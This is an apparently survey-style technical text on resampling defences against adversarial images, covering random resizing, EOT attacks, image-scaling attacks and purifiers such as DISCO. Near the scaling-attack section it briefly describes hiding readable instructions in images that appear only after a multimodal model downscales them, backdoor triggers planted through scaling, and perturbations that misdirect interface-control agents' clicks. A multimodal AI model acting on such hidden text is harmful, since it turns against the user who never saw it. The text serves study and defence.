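A well-informed attacker can optimise against a fixed filter. One remedy is to randomise the resampling for every image, so that an attacker who knows the procedure still cannot know which version of the image the classifier will see. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known defence of this kind. It needs no training, takes very little computation, and works in front of an existing network.

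### Two random steps

The networks in the paper take images of 299 × 299 pixels. The defence picks a random whole number from 299 to 330 and resizes the image to that width and height. It then places the resized image at a random position on a canvas of 331 × 331 pixels, fills the rest with zeros, and passes the canvas to the classifier.

If W′ and H′ are the width and height after resizing, and W″ and H″ those of the canvas, the number of possible positions is

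(W″ − W′ + 1) × (H″ − H′ + 1)

An image resized to 299 pixels can be padded in 1,089 different positions, one resized to 310 pixels in 484 (22 × 22), and one resized to 330 pixels in only 4. The 32 possible sizes give 12,528 combinations of size and position in total. If every size is equally likely, each combination at 330 pixels appears on average once in 128 images, and each combination at 299 pixels once in about 35,000.

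Padding moves the whole picture by whole pixels, and resizing stretches it evenly. Even at the largest size, the displacements of two neighbouring pixels differ by less than a tenth of a pixel, so outlines stay smooth. This is why the defence reduces clean accuracy so much less than the independent random shifts in the previous section. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four test networks labelled correctly, accuracy with the defence was between 97.3% and 99.3%. Using only correctly labelled photographs slightly exaggerates the loss, because the defence had no errors to correct.

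### The original results

Xie and colleagues tested three attackers. The first did not know about the defence and attacked the undefended network. The second knew about the defence and computed its perturbation using a single fixed pattern, which placed the image at its original size in the centre of the canvas. The third and strongest computed one perturbation against 21 fixed patterns together, covering five sizes and up to five positions for each size.

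The table gives the results for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. DeepFool and C&W (Carlini and Wagner) are iterative attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The last column comes from a subset of 500 images.

| Attack | No defence | Defence, oblivious attack | Defence, one pattern attacked | Defence, 21 patterns attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
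| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The near-perfect figures depend heavily on the choice of attack. DeepFool stops about as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image so close to the boundary between two classes that almost any disturbance can push it back. An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this explanation. Randomly changing the brightness, which moves no pixels, restored the correct label for 79.4% of the DeepFool images and 34.5% of the C&W images. Against FGSM at 10/255, accuracy was 33.2% with the brightness change and 33.0% for the undefended network.

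To study resizing and padding separately, Xie and colleagues enlarged 500 images to 330 pixels and had the defence resize them to 331. This gave 99.4% accuracy against DeepFool, 97.8% against C&W and 51.0% against FGSM at 10/255. They took this as evidence that even a tiny change of scale destroys perturbations. This version of the defence always performs the same resize, so it contains no randomness. It still did as well as the full defence against an oblivious attacker, so randomness can only matter once the attacker knows about the resizing.

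In the padding test, the attacker targeted three of the four possible positions and the defence used the fourth. Accuracy was 97.2% against DeepFool and 70.2% against C&W, but 38.8% against FGSM at 10/255, only 4.3 points higher than on the three attacked positions. The benefit was even smaller in the CIFAR-10 test in the previous section, where moving the image by whole pixels left less than 1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The datasets and networks differ, but the main reason is probably that AutoAttack, like FGSM, usually changes the image as much as it is allowed to, which leaves it well inside the wrong class.

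Xie and colleagues also entered the defence in the 2017 contest, placing it in front of an adversarially trained network. They narrowed the range of sizes to 310–330 pixels, flipped images horizontally with probability one half, and averaged the network's predictions over 30 patterns. The entry scored 92.4% against 156 attacks and came second among 107 defences, while the same network alone scored 77.3% and came 56th. Kurakin and colleagues also published each defence's accuracy against the most effective attack on it. This entry's was 25.2%, even though the attackers did not know about the random layers.

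### Random crops and the value of a secret

Guo and colleagues tested a more drastic version of the same idea, based on cropping. Their defence cuts 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions. Each square covers only 16% of the image and can lie in any of 135 × 135 = 18,225 positions.

Against oblivious attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, this defence gave the correct label for 40% to 60% of the images. The highest accuracy one could expect was 76%. In a harder test, the attacker had the exact network used with the cropping but did not know about the cropping. Accuracy ranged from 41% under C&W to 50% under FGSM.

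Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness was particularly crucial to a strong defence. They reasoned that an attacker must find one perturbation that works for the whole distribution of possible inputs, which is harder than fooling the classifier on one input. This reasoning is correct, but none of their attackers tried to find such a perturbation, so the experiments could not measure how much harder it is. Their first round of tests also produced a partial counterexample, because the quilting defence restored 30% to 40% of the images even though it always chose the nearest patch, with no random draw.

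### Attacking the average

Expectation over transformation (EOT), the algorithm from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, deals with the whole distribution by looking for the perturbation that does the most damage on average:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the average over t ~ T of L( f(t(x + δ)), y )

Here t is one random pattern and T is the distribution from which the defence draws it. An attacker who knows the code of the defence knows T, and does not need to know which t will come next. The method is practical because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

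∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ]

Each step of the attack therefore goes as follows.

1. Draw k patterns at random from T.
2. Resize and pad the current image according to each pattern, run the classifier, and carry the gradient of the loss back to the original pixels.
3. Average the k gradients.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step with the averaged gradient, and return to step 1 with new patterns.

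Neither padding nor interpolation makes step 2 difficult. The attacker discards the gradient at the padded zeros, then backpropagates the rest through the interpolation, using the same weights that combined the pixels in the forward pass.

The number of possible patterns hardly affects this attack, just as a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. The attack depends on the number of draws and how much the better direction varies between patterns. Suppose that raising one colour value increases the loss under 60% of the patterns and reduces it by the same amount under the other 40%. A single draw gives the attacker the better direction 60% of the time, the majority of 25 draws about 85% of the time, and the majority of 100 draws about 97%. These figures hold whether the defence has 12,528 patterns or a billion.

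The disagreement weakens the attack. In this example, a perturbation that follows the majority at every pixel has on average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the effect it would have if all patterns agreed. Attacks can usually withstand this fivefold loss because they are far more than five times as strong as they need to be. In the resolution study described in the previous section, an ordinary network with 400-pixel inputs failed at a typical change of about a third of a colour step, and researchers commonly allow the attacker 4 or 8 steps.

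A more formal argument also explains why the number of patterns gives no protection. *Stochastic Security* (2020) defines a randomised defence by its average output, F(x) = E[f(T(x))], where T(x) is the randomly processed image. Although T is random, F is deterministic and has its own adversarial examples, which an attacker can search for. A defender who averages over many draws to get steadier answers, as both teams did with 30, comes closer to computing F and loses much of the unpredictability.

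*Stochastic Security* uses the same definition to argue that an attack should count as successful only after enough draws to estimate F accurately. Evaluators typically used only 10 to 30 draws, and an image that fools the classifier on one sample of that size may not fool F. The appropriate test also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a perturbed image fools the defence on half of its draws, an attacker who can submit it five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

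### What EOT did to both defences

Athalye and colleagues attacked Xie's defence on an Inception-v3 classifier, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. For each ImageNet image, they chose a wrong class at random and tried to make the classifier predict it. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws of the resizing and padding. The attack reached 100% targeted success and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, compared with 32.8% under the strongest attack in Xie's paper.

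Xie and colleagues considered attacking all the patterns but called this "computationally impossible" and said it might not even converge. They instead attacked the 21 fixed patterns. With C&W, this reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.6% on those patterns, but the defence kept 62.9% accuracy on freshly drawn ones because the perturbation had overfitted to the patterns used in the attack. EOT avoids this by drawing new patterns at every step.

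EOT needs roughly k times as much computation per step as a plain attack. Athalye and colleagues argue that this does not make the defence more robust, even if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to compute instead of one.

The team defeated Guo's cropping and rescaling by applying EOT directly. For the quilting and total variation defences, which are also hard to differentiate, they added BPDA, which a later section covers. Against the strongest of Guo's defences, they reduced accuracy to 0% and achieved 100% targeted success with the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues had considered, about 1% of the image's magnitude. Most of the original comparisons had used perturbations of 6%.

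Averaging gradients over random draws has also worked against other random transformations. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested random JPEG compression, blurring, colour jitter and greyscale conversion, applied to the input of a network that labels every pixel of a street or indoor scene. When the attack averaged gradients over just 10 draws, JPEG compression and blurring improved robustness only marginally, and the colour changes did not improve it.

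### Why more randomness is not a way out

A defender could respond by making the transformations more varied, so that no single perturbation works against most of them. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) examines this possibility and reports that most published defences have too little randomness to stop even standard PGD, let alone EOT. Its experiments included random cropping and random rescaling.

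PGD can succeed without explicit averaging because it takes many small steps, and a random defence draws a new pattern at each one. Errors in different steps tend to cancel, so a long attack with small steps does much of the averaging that EOT does within a step. The claim that randomness at least forces the attacker to use a special method is therefore also doubtful.

The other problem is a trade-off between robustness and invariance, where invariance means that the classifier gives the same answer however the defence transforms the image. Strong random transformations hinder attacks, but they also make the classifier mislabel clean images. Training on transformed images restores accuracy on clean ones by making the classifier more invariant, but this weakens the defence.

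Suppose a classifier f is perfectly invariant to resizing and padding, so that f(t(z)) = f(z) for every pattern t and every image z. The defence then doesn't lower clean accuracy, but it doesn't stop attacks either, because if x + δ fools f, then f(t(x + δ)) = f(x + δ), which is still the wrong label. More generally, if an attacked image keeps its wrong label under 98% of the patterns, the defence can correct the label at most 2% of the time.

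A random defence is therefore useful only if random transformations leave the classifier's labels for clean images unchanged but make its labels for attacked images unstable. Xie's results against DeepFool fit this pattern, with clean and attacked images both labelled correctly about 98% of the time. An oblivious attack that stops at the class boundary produces unstable images. EOT searches directly for attacked images that are as stable as clean ones, and its 100% success rate shows that such images exist.

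Guo's paper advised training the classifier on the same transformations that the defence applies. Guo and colleagues noted that their cropping defence may have done well partly because the ResNet-50 had seen random crops during training. Such training helps against an oblivious attacker, but according to Gao's analysis it would also make the network easier to attack by averaging over crops.

Some findings are more favourable to random transformations. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-tested a defence that applies many of them. It found no real robustness on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, but substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, and more when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Gao, in slides on the 2022 paper, also grants that random preprocessing still makes black-box attacks harder, because these attacks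 learn from the classifier's answers and randomness makes those answers noisy. Gao nevertheless calls this family of defences unpromising and recommends looking for other uses of randomness, such as giving the attacker separate problems whose solutions do not transfer to one another. Two years earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had similarly concluded that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that was not built on a principled use of it.

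### Several resolutions at once

A recent defence based on resizing, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), gives the classifier all the sizes of an image together. The idea comes from the eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and so sees many slightly different versions of a scene.

For CIFAR-10, their method shrinks the image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarges the copies back to 32, and stacks them with the full-size image, so the classifier receives 12 colour channels instead of 3. Each copy gets random noise before and after enlarging, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small random changes of contrast and colour. Unlike Xie's defence, the method requires training the network on these stacks.

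The method also changes how the network decides. Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed that when an attack makes a network see a dog as a car, its intermediate layers still largely respond to a dog. They trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the scores with a rule called CrossMax:

- Shift each layer's scores so that its favourite class has score 0, which stops one very confident layer from dominating.
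- Shift each class's scores so that its best score across the layers is 0.
- Give each class its third-highest score, and choose the class with the highest result.

An attacker can't win by fooling one or two layers completely, because a class needs support from at least three.

The paper reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255 without adversarial training. Some adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, which would have been the best on record. The perturbations also looked meaningful to people, with an attack towards "cat" producing something like a cat. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples are interpretable in this way will also be robust.

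Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) soon re-evaluated the defence independently in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained it with its official code and added attack techniques one at a time. Their results on 100 test images, averaged over 10 runs, were as follows.

| Attack, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.9% | 64.1% |
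| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation, then applying that perturbation to the real defence. CrossMax passes on the score of whichever layer ranks third, and this layer changes as the attack proceeds, so the gradient is a poor guide. The randomness also made the gradient less reliable. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a spiky surface that became much smoother once they fixed the random draws. The final attack used up to 100 draws per step, and using more brought no consistent improvement.

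AutoAttack missed most of this vulnerability. Its standard version assumes a deterministic defence and searches for an image that the classifier misclassifies once. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* argues that an attacker of a random defence should instead maximise the expected loss. AutoAttack also has a mode for random defences, which averages over 20 draws.

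A bug in the original version of the re-evaluation let each successive stage of the attack add up to 8/255, so the total perturbation could be ten times the limit. Fort found the error and described it in a 2025 note. Zhang and colleagues corrected their report and added results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. They now recommend saving the attacked images to disk and checking them with a separate program. The table gives the corrected figures.

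About 11% is better than the 0% of an undefended network, but far below the 46% to 47% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models behind the 72% figure, or those with adversarial training, because neither the models nor their training code was public. The high claims for those versions have therefore been neither independently supported nor directly refuted. The tested model is evidence against the hypothesis about interpretable perturbations, because its gradients look meaningful but it has very little robustness.

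### Resizing as an attacker's tool

Random resizing also helps attackers who cannot see the target network. They compute a perturbation on their own networks and hope that it transfers to the target, but it often doesn't if it fits those networks too closely. Randomly transforming the image at every step of the attack makes such a close fit less likely.

Sangxia Huang used this method to take second place in both attack tracks of the 2017 contest, as Kurakin and colleagues describe. The attack ran iterated FGSM against seven networks at once. At each step it applied small random projective transformations, which include scaling, shifting and tilting, and averaged the gradients over a few draws. This is the EOT objective, also averaged over networks.

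At a perturbation limit of 16/255, the untargeted attack fooled Inception V4, which was not among the seven networks, on 91.7% of the images. It fooled two adversarially trained networks, also outside the seven, on 62.8% and 58.1%. When each of the top five entries faced the defence that best resisted it, Huang's had the highest success rate, at 34%, compared with 14% for the winning attack. The report gives no result for the attack without the transformations, so it is unclear how much they contributed to its success.

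Huang left the transformations out of targeted attacks because they severely reduced the success rate, even on networks whose weights were available. The images usually still received a wrong label, but not the intended one. Athalye and colleagues, who were not bound by the contest's limit of 500 seconds per 100 images, later achieved 100% targeted success against random resizing.

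## Attacks that exploit or survive image scaling

Most vision systems already resample every picture, because the network accepts only one input size. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined nine well-known networks, all of which used a fixed size, such as 224 × 224 pixels for VGG and ResNet. Even systems with their own cameras often need resizing. NVIDIA's sample self-driving models take images of 200 × 66 pixels, and none of the cameras it recommended produced that size. This routine resizing does little to protect these systems and can give an attacker a new way to attack them.

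### Pixels the resizer never reads

Shrinking an image from 1000 × 1000 to 250 × 250 pixels with nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each 4 × 4 block and discards the other fifteen. An attacker who overwrites the 62,500 copied pixels, 6.25% of the image, controls the whole output, while a person looking at the full-size image sees mostly unaltered pixels.

Xiao and colleagues exploited image scaling to make a picture of a sheep that became a picture of a wolf when a program shrank it. A sample classifier labelled it "White Wolf", and Baidu's online service returned "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. Both classifiers correctly identified a wolf in the shrunken image they received.

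To build such an image, the attacker starts with a source picture S and a small target picture T, and looks for the least noticeable change Δ that turns one into the other during scaling:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ η at every pixel

where η is a small tolerance. Common libraries scale rows and columns separately, and each step is a matrix multiplication, so the attacker can solve the problem one row or column at a time.

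The attack needs no gradients or weights from the classifier, only the scaling method and the output size. It also sets no limit ε on the change to each pixel, so a few pixels can change by 200 intensity levels. Adversarial training doesn't help, because if the scaled image shows a wolf, even a perfectly robust classifier should label it a wolf. The attack also worked on image services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which keep their scaling details hidden. Only a few scaling methods are in common use, so the attackers could find the right settings by trial and error.

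In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) traced the weakness to aliasing, which scaling attacks cause deliberately. Aliasing occurs when a program samples an image too sparsely, so that fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern. For example, brightening every fourth pixel adds fine stripes to a large picture, but a resizer that reads only those pixels returns a small picture that is uniformly brighter.

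### How much of the image each method uses

If a scaling method reads a window σ pixels wide for each output pixel and shrinks the image by a factor β in each direction, it uses at most (σ/β)² of the source pixels. How evenly it weights those pixels also affects how large a change an attacker needs. If an output pixel is a weighted sum of source pixels with weights w, and the windows don't overlap, the smallest change to the source that shifts the output pixel by t has a squared Euclidean norm of t²/‖w‖². The table applies this formula to a fourfold reduction, ignoring the pixel value limits of 0 and 255. The bilinear and bicubic rows use OpenCV's weights, with each sampling point at the centre of its block.

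| Method | Pixels used in each 4 × 4 block | Typical change per source pixel needed to alter the output by 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 25 |
| Bilinear, fixed width 2 | 4 | 50 |
| Bicubic, fixed width 4 | 16, unevenly weighted | 35 |
| Area averaging | 16, equally weighted | 100 |

Bicubic scaling reads four times as many pixels as bilinear scaling but is easier for an attacker to control, because most of its weight falls on the middle four pixels. With area averaging, the full-size image has to change as much as the small one, so the attacker gains nothing from the downscaling.

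Whether a scaling method is safe depends on how the library implements it. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues inspected, OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear window 2 pixels wide however much the image shrank. Pillow widened it to 2β pixels, where β is the scaling ratio, so that neighbouring windows overlapped and every pixel was read. Pillow also widened the window for bicubic scaling, but not for nearest neighbour.

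In tests on 600 pairs of ImageNet pictures, the attack could produce the target's label with all three libraries (OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow). The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear scaling. The libraries differed much more in whether people could spot the manipulation. In a study with 36 participants, most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow went unnoticed once the reduction factor exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, participants always noticed the hidden picture.

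### Closing the gap

Quiring's team also attacked area averaging with full knowledge of the method. One attack spread small changes over every pixel in a block, while another set as few pixels as possible to black or white. Both always produced the target image, but they largely overwrote the source. Average quality was 8.6 and 6.7 decibels respectively, or typical errors of about 95 and 118 colour steps. Choosing a source that already resembled the target reduced the error to about 40 steps for the better attack, but the target remained visible every time. An attack adapted to Pillow tried to confine large changes to a few pixels, but it succeeded once in 240 attempts and left obvious traces.

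Area averaging still mixes the manipulated pixels into the output, and the faint remains of the target sometimes prevent the classifier from recovering the correct label. Quiring and colleagues therefore designed a repair that runs before a vulnerable scaler:

1. Work out which pixels the scaler will read.
2. Around each of them, take a window 2β pixels wide and leave out any other pixels that the scaler will read.
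3. Replace the central pixel with the median of the rest.

This restored the source picture's label for at least 99.6% of the attacked images and gave the correct output for about 99% of unmodified ones. An attacker who knew about the repair had to change roughly 40% of each window before the attack began to work, and changing even 20% left clear traces. The repair may be less suitable for a camera's raw sensor data. *Adversarial RAW* (2022), which moves the attack to that stage, warns that median filtering is not necessarily reliable there, because a defence must restore the altered points without damaging the rest of the picture.

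An operator can instead try to detect the attack. *Decamouflage* (2020) applies a filter that keeps the darkest value in each small block and compares the result with the original. The filter tends to expose the hidden picture. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection of attacks that replace the whole scaled image, even when the attacker adapts to the detector. With detection, the operator must still deal with rejected images, whereas a safe scaler lets the system carry on.

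The attack can also compromise a model during training. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) describes hiding backdoor triggers in training images, where a person checking the full-size files would miss them.

In August 2020, Rieck said in a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020) that nobody had yet reported a real attack. Five years later, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the same weakness in multimodal systems, which accept pictures along with text. Its images looked harmless at full size but showed readable text once the system shrank them. This is more serious than a wrong label, because a model that follows written instructions may act on text its user never saw.

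### Perturbations built to survive resizing

An ordinary perturbation has to survive resizing, but it does not make the resized image show a different picture. The most detailed recent evidence on this comes from photo owners who use protective perturbations, which are small changes added to a photo before publication so that AI editing tools produce a spoiled result. The editing tool's resizing step acts as an accidental resampling defence.

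*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much protection resizing removes. Photos often have 10 to 30 megapixels, while editors work at 0.25 to 4 megapixels, so a 12-megapixel photo shrinks by a factor between 1.7 and 7.1 in each direction. The photo's owner doesn't know which factor the editor will use.

A perturbation computed at full size looks much like white noise, and shrinking an image by a factor of s keeps only about 1/s² of the noise's squared size. To measure protection, the team made the same edit to the protected and unprotected photos and compared the results using LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. A higher value means that the perturbation disrupted the edit more. On 2-megapixel photos, LPIPS was 0.157 without shrinking. It fell by about half, to 0.077, at half the width and by 72%, to 0.044, at a third.

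Computing the perturbation on a one-megapixel copy and enlarging it works best for small reductions and fades as the photo shrinks further. The usual remedy is EOT, which here averages over random scales, but a good average can hide weak protection at the ends of the range. The team's method, SRIM, instead tries to strengthen the weakest scale:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the minimum over s of D(s, δ)

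Here D is the relative change that δ causes in the output of the editor's encoder, which compresses a picture into a code. SRIM spaces reduction factors evenly on a logarithmic scale, using six for a 12-megapixel photo. At each of 200 steps, it picks one factor, favouring those where protection has recently been weakest, and shrinks the photo by that factor with a randomly chosen filter. It then backpropagates the gradient through the resize and updates the full-size perturbation.

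The test used 160 photos, two editing instructions and ε = 4/255. The table gives the average LPIPS at whichever tested scale was worst for the owner.

| Editor | Best published method with EOT | SRIM's objective with EOT | SRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein 4B | 0.192 | 0.382 | 0.463 |
| FLUX.2-klein 9B | 0.184 | 0.367 | 0.450 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.166 | 0.319 | 0.386 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0.269 |

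SRIM more than doubles the best published figure on the three FLUX.2 editors, but the middle column, which combines its objective with ordinary EOT, shows that most of this gain comes from the objective. The search for the weakest scale may matter even less than the remaining gain suggests. In a smaller test, picking the six factors almost uniformly gave a worst case of 0.406, compared with 0.398 for the default setting and 0.360 for EOT. The important factor seems to be giving the ends of the range enough weight. The comparison at the largest tested reduction, a factor of 8, is also a little awkward because, for a photo of median size, it lies outside the range that both methods trained on.

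SRIM's perturbation is somewhat more visible than those of the other methods at the same ε. At equal visibility, SRIM still scored about twice as high as the best published method, 0.341 against 0.159.

The choice of resizing filter barely changed SRIM's score, which was 0.398 with Lanczos, a filter not used in its training, and 0.397 with both bicubic and box filters. JPEG compression at quality 75, applied after shrinking, cut the score to 0.150, and adding noise before the compression cut it to as little as 0.077. SRIM's training included resizing but not compression.

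Someone who wants to edit a protected photo could also rebuild it with another AI model first. SRIM survived a pass through an encoder and decoder, but they were the same ones used to compute its perturbation. A different model would be a harder test. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that protective perturbations transfer poorly between models, and that rebuilding a photo with a different model can make it editable again.

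### When the attacker ignores the filter

Simple preprocessing looks far stronger when the attacker does not account for it. *MissClick* tested JPEG compression and blur against such an attack on OS-Atlas and UGround, two interface-control models published in 2025. At ε = 16/255 and without a filter, the attack moved the click off the correct element in 75.07% of tasks on OS-Atlas and 72.93% on UGround. Either filter cut this to between 13% and 21%. Without a filter, the attack also steered the click to a chosen element in 44.86% and 62.67% of tasks, respectively, and the filters almost stopped this.

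The filters themselves may cause some of the remaining misses, since they lower clean accuracy by up to 4.95 percentage points and the untargeted test counts any miss as a success for the attacker. *MissClick* didn't test resizing and leaves adaptive defences to future work. SRIM's results suggest that an attacker who included the filters in the optimisation would do considerably better.

### Choosing a resampler

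Area averaging is the safest simple choice against scaling attacks for a system that has to shrink its inputs. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods also resisted these attacks in the tests, and the median repair can protect a system that has to keep a vulnerable scaler.

None of these choices stops an ordinary perturbation. To make a picture of a sheep turn into a wolf when scaled down by area averaging, an attacker may have to visibly change the full-size picture, by around 100 steps, but fooling a classifier often takes fewer than 8. A small-image perturbation survives area averaging at full strength if the attacker copies it across the matching blocks of the large image, as described in the section on fixed interpolation. Guo, Lin and colleagues prove that, for scaling methods without negative weights, the scaled perturbation can never exceed the original limit. Bicubic scaling does have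 negative weights, and with OpenCV's version at a fourfold reduction, a perturbation whose signs match those of the weights can grow from 8 steps to about 15.

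## Rebuilding the image with a local implicit function

Bilinear interpolation and area averaging mix neighbouring pixels using weights that don't depend on the image's content. A trained network can use context, for example to keep an edge sharp while smoothing a faint speckle. The local implicit image function (LIIF) is one such network, originally developed to enlarge photographs. DISCO and IRAD both use it to reconstruct the image before classification.

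### One query point through LIIF

In *Learning Continuous Image Representation with Local Implicit Image Function*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2020) represent a picture as a function that returns a colour for any position, so it can be drawn at any size. Earlier networks of this type encoded the whole picture as one list of numbers, which worked for handwritten digits but lost the detail of photographs. Their method, LIIF, uses many such lists spread across the picture.

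LIIF has two parts. The encoder is a convolutional network that gives each pixel a feature vector z, a list of numbers describing the pixel and its surroundings. The second part is a small five-layer network, h, which takes a feature vector and an offset and returns a colour. In the simplest version, the colour at a query point q comes from the nearest pixel, at position v:

φ(q) = h(z, q − v)

This can leave visible seams, because the colour may jump where the nearest pixel changes. LIIF therefore makes four predictions, one from each surrounding pixel, and blends them:

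φ(q) = Σₜ (Sₜ / S) · h(zₜ, q − vₜ)

Here t runs over the four pixels, Sₜ is the area of the rectangle between q and the pixel diagonally opposite t, and S is the sum of the four areas.

Take the earlier patch of four grey pixels, with 80 and 112 in the top row and 144 and 208 in the bottom row. Let q lie a quarter of a pixel below and a quarter to the right of the top-left pixel.

1. The encoder computes a feature vector for each of the four pixels.
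2. The program works out the offset from each pixel to q. With rows first, these are (0.25, 0.25) from the top-left pixel, (0.25, −0.75) from the top-right, (−0.75, 0.25) from the bottom-left and (−0.75, −0.75) from the bottom-right.
3. The network h runs four times, once for each pixel, and each run predicts the colour at q. Suppose the predictions are 88, 96, 96 and 104.
4. The program blends them. The top-left prediction has the largest weight, 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, because q is closest to that pixel:

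0.5625 × 88 + 0.1875 × 96 + 0.1875 × 96 + 0.0625 × 104 = 92

These are the weights used in bilinear interpolation, which applies them to the four pixels' own colours and returns 106. LIIF applies them to four predictions of the colour at the point. If h ignored the offset and returned each pixel's own colour, LIIF would be the same as bilinear interpolation.

LIIF gives h more information in two ways. It joins each feature vector to those of the eight surrounding pixels, and it adds the height and width of the output pixel, since a large pixel should show the average colour of a wider area.

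Chen and colleagues trained both parts together on super-resolution. They shrank photographs by random factors between 1 and 4, and the network had to predict the original colours from the shrunken copy. When it doubled the size of unseen photographs, its typical error was about 4.7 colour steps out of 255, compared with 7.2 for bicubic interpolation. It could also enlarge pictures thirtyfold, well beyond its training range, but its error was then only slightly lower than that of bicubic interpolation (about 24 steps against 27).

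### From enlarging to cleaning

Ho and Vasconcelos (2022), in *DISCO*, turned LIIF into a defence by changing what it learns. They hypothesise that natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel grids, and that an attack moves an image just outside this region. Several earlier defences tried to move the image back with generative models of whole images, but such models are hard to train, and existing attacks easily defeated these defences.

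They mainly argue that a defender should only need to model what small patches normally look like, given the damaged patch. A model that can generate a whole picture is unnecessary because the defender already has the picture, slightly damaged, and an attack too faint to see is unlikely to have changed its overall layout. To illustrate this, they spliced two attacked images together and joined an attacked image to pure noise. These composites are unnatural as wholes, but DISCO can still work on them one neighbourhood at a time.

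DISCO's encoder has 15 residual blocks, each with two convolutional layers and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. It produces 64 features per pixel, and a small network like LIIF's then takes a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of them as input. The whole purifier has about 1.6 million parameters, far fewer than most recent image classifiers.

For training, Ho and Vasconcelos made 50,000 pairs of clean and attacked images per dataset, using PGD with 100 steps and a limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack targeted a ResNet-18, a fairly small classifier. They cropped patches from the same place in both images, 48 pixels wide for ImageNet, and minimised the L1 loss, which is the sum of the absolute colour differences:

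‖g(x + δ) − x‖₁

where g is the purifier, x the clean patch and x + δ the attacked one.

If the output has the same size as the input, each query point lies exactly on a pixel. The offset to that pixel is then zero, and its prediction receives all the weight. The shift map Δ in the resampling formula is thus zero everywhere, and DISCO amounts to a convolutional denoiser. All of its protection must then come from what the network has learned, since it does not shift the reading points as IRAD later did.

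The implicit function uses only nearby features, but each feature can depend on distant pixels. With the usual 3 × 3 filters, the encoder's thirty convolutional layers let a feature depend on pixels up to 30 positions away. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of features can contain information from nearly the whole image. The reach of each feature probably explains an ImageNet result that Ho and Vasconcelos found somewhat surprising. When they gave the small network a single feature vector, clean accuracy was 71.22% and robust accuracy 69.52%, close to the 72.64% and 68.20% of the standard version. With a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, clean accuracy rose to 74.22%, but robust accuracy fell to 60.10%.

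### Accuracy against an oblivious attacker

DISCO lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points and corrected most images attacked with AutoAttack. The attacks were generated without taking DISCO into account. The table compares Ho and Vasconcelos's results for DISCO with those of the leading adversarially trained network in their main comparison for each dataset. The CIFAR classifiers are WideResNet-28-10, and the ImageNet classifier is ResNet-50.

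| Dataset and limit | Clean, no defence | Clean, DISCO | Robust, DISCO | Robust, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 89.26% | 85.56% | 66.58% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 80.37% | 72.07% | 67.93% | 36.88% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.52% | 72.64% | 68.20% | 38.14% |

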